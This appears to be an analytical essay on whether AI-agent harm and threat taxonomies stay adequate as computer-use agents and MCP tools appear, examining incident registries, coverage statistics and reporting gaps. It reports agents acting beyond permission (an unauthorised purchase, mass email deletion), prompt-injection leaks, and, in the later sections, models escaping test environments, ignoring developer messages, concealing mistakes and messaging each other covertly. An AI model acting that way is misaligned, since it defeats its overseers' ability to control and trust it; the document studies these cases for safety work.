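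These two groups and Shen and colleagues each single out certain threats as new, but no threat appears by name in more than one of the three selections. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing against different baselines. Still, each selection, if taken as the gap in older lists, would give a completely different gap.

The novelty disappears under a coarser classification. Shaikh and Montaruli match all 25 classes, including the seven fully novel ones, to existing numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a general catalogue of software flaws. They use only nine numbers, and 11 of the 25 classes share the one for injection. Some matches are loose, and a strict coder would have rejected two of them. Those two classes, including one in which an attacker gradually wears down a model over several turns, have the number for prototype pollution, a programming flaw that lets an attacker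 alter the template from which software creates its objects.

Some taxonomies will almost certainly need replacing when a new protocol is introduced, because their categories are based on the parts of one protocol. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) sorts 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol into five families according to which security object an attack corrupts first, such as signing authority or the state of a transaction. It rejects grouping threats by the attacker's ultimate goal, which would have been closer to a list of consequences and easier to reuse. Sorting by security object makes sense for engineers who have to repair the protocol, but a new taxonomy of this kind is poor evidence that payment agents cause new harm.

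### What tests of computer-use agents kept and what they added

Designers of safety tests for computer use have mostly kept older ideas of harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-Blind, a set of 300 tasks in which the user asks for something harmless. OS-Blind uses the definition of harm from an earlier test, OS-Harm, under which an action is harmful if it violates typical acceptable-use policies or compromises system security, privacy or data integrity. Entering personal details on a phishing site counts as harmful, but merely visiting the site does not.

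They then drew up 12 categories from earlier tests and their own experience of risky computer use. Most, including data exfiltration, fraud, malware and harassment, are harms already known outside agent use. The category most closely tied to the screen is pop-up attacks, with 50 tasks, in which a misleading window appears while the agent is working. This category describes a route to harm, since clicking on the window could lead to either stolen data or a damaged system.

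Ding and colleagues mainly added a route to harm. They argue that earlier tests concentrated on malicious users and planted instructions, and overlooked harmless requests that turn out badly. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward a document without realising that it contains passwords. On average, six agents caused harm 3.8 times as often in OS-Blind as in OS-Harm. The two tests share a definition of harm, so checking only whether that definition was complete would have found no gap. But their tasks also differ in other ways, so the harmless wording may not explain all of the increase. The route was also not entirely new, because *CORA* (2026) lists unsafe behaviour, alongside misuse and prompt injection, among the failures that OS-Harm and similar tests expose.

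*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) similarly distinguishes hazards in the environment from explicit misuse because they call for different responses. An agent should avoid a hazard and still finish the job, but it should refuse a harmful request altogether. A list of consequences would not separate the two if both led to the same data leak.

*Alignment Is Local* (2026), which tests whether users can talk screen agents into harmful actions, gives the clearest evidence of how a scheme can adapt. Its taxonomy has six top-level categories: privacy exfiltration, over-privileged operations, protection bypass, financial actions, account tampering and unsafe content. The paper chose these to make its results comparable with other tests, and put narrower categories for particular screen operations beneath them. The top level stayed stable by design, so the taxonomy shows that this kind of scheme is workable,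 but not that every new case would fit it.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates risk categories from attack strategies across its 2,653 test cases. Maintainers of incident lists could do the same, adding a strategy when a new surface brings a new kind of attack and leaving the risk categories unchanged. Counts of harm would then stay comparable over time.

### Four cases in older categories

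Reported cases are a better test than categories invented for the purpose. The placements below are judgements based on the written definitions, and another coder might place the cases differently.

| Case | Surface | Consequence | Closest older mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator bought eggs without permission | Computer use | Financial loss | Excessive agency (good fit) |
| An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails | Email account | Loss of data | Excessive agency or memory poisoning (partial fit) |
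| Asana mixed data between customers | MCP | Violation of privacy | Failure to isolate customers' data (good fit) |
| An agent leaked data from a private GitHub repository | MCP | Violation of privacy | Prompt injection (good fit) |

One useful case is an egg purchase by an agent whose only access was through a browser. In 2025, columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, he gave Operator his address, and it needed his logins for grocery services. It then ordered a dozen eggs for $31. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that it occasionally failed to send confirmations.

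CSET's 2023 framework can record the purchase as a financial loss, even though Fowler received the eggs. Microsoft's first list can record the mechanism as "excessive agency", because Fowler had asked only for information and the agent acted on it. The AI Incident Database also classifies the purchase as unintentional and as occurring after deployment, and neither label had to change for computer use.

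The deleted emails fit the existing categories less well. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) attributes the failure to compaction, in which an agent summarises the older parts of a long conversation to save space. The summary left out the user's safety instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Nobody had poisoned the agent's memory, and excessive agency involves too little direction, whereas this user had given an instruction that the agent lost. A strict coder would want a new mechanism category. But compaction could cause this failure on any surface, so the incident isn't evidence that a new surface made the list inadequate.

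The Coalition for Secure AI's examples of MCP incidents include a May 2025 flaw at Asana, which makes work management software. The flaw let data cross between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. The incident was serious, but this kind of flaw is much older than MCP, because any online service that stores several customers' data has to keep each customer's data separate.

### Do consequence categories survive while mechanism categories break?

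In these cases, all four consequences fit an older category, and so did three of the four mechanisms. It is plausible that a new surface changes how harm happens but not what the harm is, in which case older consequence categories would still fit and older mechanism categories would not. The cases support the prediction about consequences better than the one about mechanisms.

Broad mechanism categories can remain applicable for decades. STRIDE, a scheme that two Microsoft employees wrote in 1999, has six headings: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Shen and colleagues matched every MCP-38 category to at least one of these headings. The headings that still apply include mechanisms, such as spoofing and tampering, and others that are closer to consequences, such as information disclosure and denial of service.

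Consequence categories can also cover new incidents merely because they are broad. Gaire and colleagues arrange MCP risks under the traditional security goals of integrity, confidentiality and availability, and divide each into attacks and accidents. Runaway loops that waste resources go under availability, for example. The $31 egg purchase would probably go under integrity, which includes tools that a model uses in harmful ways by mistake. That label would be correct, but readers couldn't tell from it that Fowler had lost money.

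More detailed mechanism categories fit less well. Shen and colleagues object that ATT&CK would force coders to put poisoned tool descriptions under "Supply Chain Compromise", although the mechanism is entirely different. This is probably the best example of an older mechanism category failing to fit an MCP threat. But their crosswalk puts the same threat under OWASP's supply chain category without a similar objection. Whether a category fits evidently depends on how precise the coder expects it to be.

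A list of consequences may also fail to cover new incidents if its categories are narrow. Suppose a computer-use agent changes the recovery address on a user's account and locks the user out. The user may not lose any money or data, so the case fits awkwardly into a list of financial, physical and privacy harms. *Alignment Is Local* has "account tampering" as a top-level category, and a list of consequences might need something similar. La Malfa and colleagues found a comparable gap in most older lists, which left out operational failures, but a new surface did not cause that gap.

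These studies therefore test the hypothesis only partly. A fair comparison would code the same incidents with similarly detailed consequence and mechanism lists, both written before the surface was introduced. None of the studies does that, so it is unclear how much of the mechanism lists' apparent fragility comes from classifying mechanisms and how much from having 38 categories instead of three.

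### How often has a new surface broken an older list?

Computer use and tool protocols are only two surfaces, which is too few to support a general rate. Publishers also responded to MCP differently, with Microsoft adding categories to its existing list and OWASP starting a separate one.

The share of threats that count as new ranges from zero to 44%, depending on the test for novelty. It is zero if any threat that matches an entry in CWE or OWASP's agentic list counts as old. It is 21% by the Coalition for Secure AI's count of MCP-specific threats, and 28% by Shaikh and Montaruli's count, or 44% if partially novel classes are included. None of these figures is a new-category rate, because each threat counts once, whether it happens every day or has only worked in a laboratory.

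*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) does start from reports of real problems. Of the 3,282 bug reports it collected from projects that provide MCP servers, 407 (12%) concerned MCP itself, so most of the reported bugs were not specific to the protocol. But bugs are not harms, and Taraghi and colleagues built a new taxonomy for the 407 without checking how many would have fitted an older one. The practitioners they surveyed confirmed that all the MCP categories occur in practice. As with a priori saturation, this shows that every category has instances, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy is complete.

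The evidence from incidents is even thinner. All four consequences fit older categories, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 53% of consequences needing a new category, and these four were not drawn at random. A tighter bound would need many more incidents, counted separately for computer use and for MCP. Microsoft's version 1.0 would be a good list to test this way, because testers could check whether real incidents need the same categories that Microsoft later added.

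## Can a scheme absorb every incident and still be inadequate?

A scheme whose only category is "harm" would have a new-category rate of zero and perfect agreement between coders, but its labels would be uninformative. No published scheme is this extreme, but some results that look like evidence of completeness arise partly because the categories are so broad, or coders are allowed to apply so many at once, that hardly any incident could fall outside all of them. The new-category rate can also be low because the incidents that would not have fitted never reached an archive.

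### 451 records, none without a category

The largest result so far in which every in-scope incident fit an existing category comes from the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, which they froze on 5 September 2026. They ruled 36 of these outside the scope of OWASP's agentic Top 10 and assigned each of the other 451 to at least one of the ten categories. If this were an independent test on a random sample, it would rule out more than 0.7% of in-scope incidents needing a new category.

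Kumar and colleagues write that "coverage is not independent validation", and how the records were coded explains why. Of the 451 records, 271 keep at least one code from an earlier round of curation, and five have codes that the curator set by explicit override. The remaining 175 (39%) got their codes only from written rules. These rules mostly use other fields of the same record, so a record whose trigger was already "malicious component" could receive the supply chain code without anyone rereading the source.

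The counts don't show why those 175 records had no surviving code from a curator. Perhaps nobody had tried to assign one, or somebody had tried and found no suitable category. Testing completeness would require knowing which. If a curator had rejected all ten categories for even one in ten of the 175, the new-category rate before the rules would have been about 4%.

The evidence rules also make it unlikely that an incident will fit no category. ASI02 covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges. ASI10 covers one that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. An agent that causes harm is usually doing one or the other. ASI09 applies if a person relied on the agent's wrong answer and took the harmful step. Kumar and colleagues wrote these rules, so another team that read OWASP's definitions more narrowly might have found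 gaps.

Allowing multiple codes per record makes coverage easier still. The 451 records have 964 codes, or 2.14 each on average. If someone had instead assigned each of the ten codes at random to 21.4% of records, the chance of a record receiving none would be (1 − 0.214)^10, or about 9%. Random labels at the registry's rate would therefore have covered about 91% of the records.

The registry's own trigger scheme gives a very different result on the same records. It assigns each record to exactly one of eight families, and 113 records (23%) are in the family named "other". Even if all 36 out-of-scope records were among them, 77 of the 451 in-scope records (17%) would have an OWASP code but no informative trigger family. Some records may be in "other" only because the procedure that sorts free-text descriptions into families couldn't classify their wording.

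The registry uses OWASP's codes as a searchable index, and an index should have an entry for everything, so none of this is a fault in the registry. It becomes a problem only when someone cites "451 of 451" as proof that agents fail in ten ways. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which they consider a conflict of interest in deciding what to collect and how to code it.

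### A category that took half the cases

A good score in a proper trial can also hide how broad a scheme's categories are. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance to classify five workplace scenarios each. The scenarios came from a pool that the researchers had held back when building their own list. The pool included both documented incidents and generated cases. Workers classified each scenario once with each of three lists: the new 15-category list, the 12-category list for generative AI that it extends, and the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They saw the lists in random order under neutral names and could choose "no good fit".

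The success rates were 97.7% for the new list, 96.2% for the generative-AI list and 96.9% for MIT's. If "success" means any answer except "no good fit", workers rejected the categories three, five and four times out of 130. Chance could easily produce differences that small, so on coverage alone the three lists are equally good.

But 52% of the classifications made with MIT's list fell into a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues therefore left MIT's list out of their head-to-head comparison, arguing that a catch-all category makes a list look easy to use even when its categories match the risks badly. One participant, a family doctor, considered a case in which an agent prescribed the wrong medication. The doctor said the workplace list captured the danger to the patient, while MIT's emphasised the technical failure.

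The trial was a narrow test of MIT's list, which covers AI risks of every kind. Every scenario concerned a workplace agent, so many were likely to fall in the domain for failing systems. Its subdomains might have separated them, but subdomain 7.3 alone accounts for about a quarter of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, which are much more varied than the trial's scenarios. Anyone who mainly wants to sort agent failures will need more detail than MIT's top level offers.

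### Why two teams disagree about OWASP's list

Kumar and colleagues found an OWASP code for every in-scope record, but Shen and colleagues rated the same list's coverage of tool-protocol threats as only "partial" and wrote 38 new categories. The two teams applied different standards. Kumar and colleagues needed each record to meet the evidence rule of at least one category, while Shen and colleagues wanted a single entry that describes a mechanism precisely enough for an engineer to act on it.

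The two teams therefore disagree about whether multiple labels are a flaw. Kumar and colleagues regard them as normal because incidents often involve several mechanisms. Shen and colleagues count them against the list, complaining that the rug pull falls into several OWASP agentic categories "without a precise single mapping", although their own crosswalk puts it in only one.

The teams also had different incentives. People who maintain a registry benefit if a widely known list fits all their records, whereas people proposing a new taxonomy need a gap to fill. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, the OWASP Top 10 identifies the "most critical" risks and gives builders a "clear starting point", so as a priority list it can leave out rare threats and still succeed.

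Shen and colleagues have the better case on planning defences. They compared five security tools for the Model Context Protocol with their 38 categories and concluded that the tools together cover no more than 18. But the categories listed for each tool come to only ten different ones, or 26%. The crosswalk places those ten under six of OWASP's ten agentic categories. A company that used the same five tools and tracked its defences on OWASP's list could therefore report 60% coverage, even though the tools address only some of the threats in each of the six categories.

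### What to report beside the new-category rate

Testers can guard against empty coverage by publishing a few more figures. The simplest is the share of cases in the largest category. A fuller version takes every category into account:

effective number of categories = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Here each p is one category's share of the cases, and the sum in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen cases belong to the same category. The result is 1 if all cases are in one category and 10 if they are spread evenly across ten. With 52% of cases in one of MIT's seven domains, the result can't exceed about 3.2, however evenly the rest are spread. La Malfa and colleagues' 15 categories have an effective number of about six for their generated scenarios. The two figures come from different cases, so they don't allow a fair comparison of the lists, but both are far below the number of categories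 listed.

The share of cases labelled "other" should be reported separately, because a test that counts "other" as a fit will hide it. The average number of labels per case helps readers judge how easily a case could have fit at least one category. It is 2.14 for OWASP's codes in the registry and 1.64 for the failure modes of Wang and colleagues (1,142 labels on 695 incidents). One incident can involve a stolen password, a misused tool and a person who trusted the result, so a high average isn't bad in itself. But if two categories nearly always occur together, one of them probably adds little.

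Coder agreement is most useful when corrected for chance, using the formula (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). If a scheme's only category is "harm", coders have no decision to make, so observed (raw) agreement is 100%. Chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

The most informative figure is probably how often cases in the same category need the same remedy, but it is also the hardest to obtain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two crashes involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A coarse taxonomy could assign both crashes the same harm (physical injury) and the same technical cause (conditions unlike the training data), even though an engineer would have to repair different things.

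To measure this, a tester could draw random pairs of cases from each category and ask engineers whether one change would have prevented both. The question has to specify who makes the change, because two cases can share a remedy for the developer but not for the user. Ezell and colleagues point out that a developer might respond to a planted instruction by filtering inputs better, while someone else might block the website that contained it.

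Even a scheme organised around remedies can fail by grouping problems that need different ones. The third of Shen and colleagues' five countermeasure groups contains both impersonated servers, which they say require cryptographic controls, and ordinary web vulnerabilities, which they say require secure coding practices.

The two extremes in the table show why no single measure is enough.

| Measure | Only category is "harm" | A new category for every incident | Published example |
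|---|---|---|---|
| New-category rate | 0% | 100% | 0 of 451 for OWASP's list, in the registry of Kumar and colleagues |
| Share in the largest category | 100% | Close to 0% | 52% for MIT's domains, in the trial by La Malfa and colleagues |
| Residual share | 0% | 0% | 23% for the registry's trigger families |
| Labels per case | 1 | 1 | 1.64 for the failure modes of Wang and colleagues |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Undefined | Undefined | 0.74 to 0.93 for the same failure modes |
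| Same category, same remedy | Rarely | No pairs to compare | Not always, in the groups of Shen and colleagues |

### How far to split

Maintainers can improve several of these figures by splitting categories, but there is no clear point at which to stop. Shen and colleagues' rule of separating threats that need different remedies would, if applied strictly, separate almost any two incidents, because no two systems need exactly the same repair. Small categories also contain too few incidents to show whether a kind of harm is becoming more common. Splitting gives coders more boundaries to disagree about and makes new counts no longer comparable with earlier ones.

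Missing evidence also limits how detailed a taxonomy can be. Wang and colleagues considered recording whether an agent needed approval, ran in the background or persisted between sessions, but incident reports so rarely give these details that they settled for two levels of autonomy, low and high. They acknowledge that an agent's autonomy counts as "high" whether a user approves its plan in advance or only reads a summary afterwards, although in the first case the user could have stopped it. Kumar and colleagues faced the same difficulty. For 390 of their 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed, and the field for an agent's level of tool access is "unknown" in every record, so finer categories would mostly have produced more unknowns.

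Maintainers can keep their totals comparable by adding new detail at a lower level of the taxonomy. If they do, they should publish a new-category rate for each level, because a top level that never changes may just be very broad.

Separate dimensions need fewer options to make the same distinctions. The registry records an agent's causal role (four options), how the event became public (four), the surface (12) and the trigger (eight). Coders have to learn only 28 options, which give 4 × 4 × 12 × 8 = 1,536 combinations, and more when an incident involves several surfaces.

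Most combinations will have few cases or none. Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, only two failures outside research and disclosure involved an agent that needed human approval. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate how approval affects harm. Dimensions can also overlap. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, but concede that the reward an agent was trained on could count as part of the system or as part of its task. They advise analysts to choose whichever label best helps them find a correction. That is sensible for an investigation, but a test that compares coders would need a firmer rule.

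### The incidents an archive never receives

A detailed scheme that scores well on every measure may still have been tested on the wrong incidents. If familiar and unfamiliar incidents are equally likely to become public, finding 100 incidents that all fit existing categories rules out a rate above 3% for incidents that need a new one. If familiar incidents are five times as likely to become public, the same finding rules out only rates above about 13%, because unfamiliar incidents are underrepresented in the archive. If they are 50 times as likely, the true rate could be 60% and all 100 incidents could still fit.

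Nobody knows the real ratio of familiar to unfamiliar incidents. Several things suggest that public collections are a narrow sample, though they may over-represent unfamiliar incidents in some places because security researchers like to publish new tricks.

The first is that many of the records come from a few sources. One independent research site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records of generative agents acting, and ten sites supplied 170, just over half. When Kumar and colleagues removed those ten, the share of records with realised harm rose from 24% to 40%. They also recalculated the uncertainty in the 24% figure by resampling whole sites instead of single records, and the interval widened from 20–29% to 15–38%. About 50 independent records would give an interval that wide. If the 451 records with OWASP codes were equally dependent on one another, they would be equivalent to about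 70 independent records, and finding no new category among them would be consistent with a new-category rate of up to 4% instead of 0.7%.

Two databases can also miss each other's incidents. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and only six of the 30 different incidents (20%) were in both. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations. AIAAIC had six of the AI Incident Database's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If AIAAIC's 20 incidents are likewise 37.5% of the total, there are about 53, and the two databases together hold little more than half of them.

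That estimate could be too high or too low. Some incidents may be in both databases with "agent" in only one title, which would make the overlap look too small and the total too large. More seriously, both databases rely on press reports, so they miss any incident that no journalist heard about, and the true total could be far higher. Kumar and colleagues reject this kind of inference for their own 17 kinds of source, because the number of undisclosed events can't be inferred from duplicates among overlapping sources.

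Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the project's public site, requires a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation for every record. Leads without them are quarantined, and there were 52 of these when Kumar and colleagues froze the data. The rule keeps out rumours, but it also favours incidents at organisations that publish what went wrong.

Successful defences can also reduce the number of recorded incidents. OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications again ranks prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are relatively few. SC Media links the high ranking to the effort practitioners put into mitigation. If that effort works, a serious kind of failure could have very few incidents, and any test based on recorded incidents would miss its variants.

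#### Harms without a date

Some harms never become incidents because they develop gradually. An accountant who relies on an agent may check its figures less and less and, after two years, lose the ability to check them. No single task went wrong, so there is no event to report.

La Malfa and colleagues call this "capability erosion". It accounts for 1,782 of their 8,356 generated scenarios (21.3%), most of which describe workers losing the habit of questioning the agent more than losing a manual skill. The model that wrote the scenarios rated 79% of them as limited in severity. Wang and colleagues have a category for unhealthy dependency, but it contains only 54 of their 695 incidents (8%), and their examples at low autonomy mostly concern emotional attachment to chatbots.

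These shares can't be compared as rates, because the 21.3% reflects one model's answers to one prompt. They do illustrate a weakness of testing on incidents alone. A harm list with no category for lost skill could pass a test on thousands of incidents. A maintainer who followed the rule that every category needs at least one real case might even delete a lost-skill category.

#### Tens of thousands of internal cases

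AI companies hold many cases that outsiders have not seen. In *Scoop*, a September Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources told Mills that the models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from isolated test environments, hijacked websites and set up message boards. Many of the cases had not become public. By comparison, the registry has only 487 records, and Wang and colleagues' collection has only 695 incidents.

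But the comparison exaggerates the gap. Most of the cases were not known to have caused harm in the real world, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, so many would count as demonstrations. Running many tests also produces many cases. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, all of which might belong to one category.

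The few cases that companies have described are more useful for judging a taxonomy than the total. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes what OpenAI made public ten days before Mills's report. In one case, an unreleased model used its own summaries of earlier work to instruct itself to ignore messages from the developer. In another, models in separate training samples exchanged requests and answers through an internal software repository. Others concealed mistakes, looked for exposed access keys, or uploaded files to public sites without permission.

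Under the registry's evidence rules, a coder could put all six incidents in one OWASP category, ASI10 ("Rogue Agents"), as deceptive or harmful behaviour outside an agent's authorised scope. The summaries would also fit ASI06, which covers corrupted context, although most people would imagine an outsider doing the corrupting. The improvised message board doesn't fit the category for insecure communication between agents, which requires someone to inject, spoof, replay, intercept or alter a message. Here the messages were genuine, and the problem was that the agents were communicating at all. A test would record six fits and no new category, even though stopping agents from secretly messaging each other and stopping an agent from writing notes to itself are different engineering problems.

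Wang and colleagues' taxonomy would leave out the message board altogether, because failures that unfold entirely among agents are outside its scope.

Public disclosure is also late and voluntary. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI announced dated from the previous October, about 11 months earlier. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those needing minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, will take longer. An OpenAI researcher told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. An archive's share of unfamiliar incidents may therefore depend on which companies choose to publish.

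### Records that would allow a better test

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that investigators need and public databases generally lack. Activity logs contain the prompts, the outside material an agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation identifies the exact version, settings and recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after, and any errors.

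They use EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show the difference. The public account shows that a malicious email reached the assistant and that its filters didn't stop the leak. It doesn't show whether the assistant failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be an error of understanding and the second an error of decision-making, and the remedies might differ. A coder with only the public account has to guess or choose a broader category. The assistant's written reasoning would help, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

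Wang and colleagues would also record how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. Neither of their two databases includes this information. With it, coders could apply distinctions that they now have to infer from news stories.

Full logs contain private and commercially sensitive material, so Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted versions and keeping complete ones for investigators. Even so, a tester who wants to recode an incident a year later may find that the evidence no longer exists. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Some customers had agreements under which companies stored nothing.

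A company could still contribute to a completeness test without publishing its logs. It could freeze a public taxonomy, code a random sample of its internal cases with "no good fit" allowed, and release only the counts. If 299 randomly chosen cases included no misfits, the upper bound on the misfit rate would be just under 1%, whether the company held 5,000 cases or 50,000. Since companies have little incentive to report awkward findings, an outside group should recode part of the sample from the full logs. Mills reports that Anthropic has commissioned a third-party safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, so this kind of access is feasible.

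Better logs would not capture the slow harms, because a log ends with the task. La Malfa and colleagues recommend regularly assessing the skills of people who work with agents and monitoring how those skills change over time. They propose these measures as safeguards, but the results could also show whether a harm list needs a category that incident reports would never have revealed.
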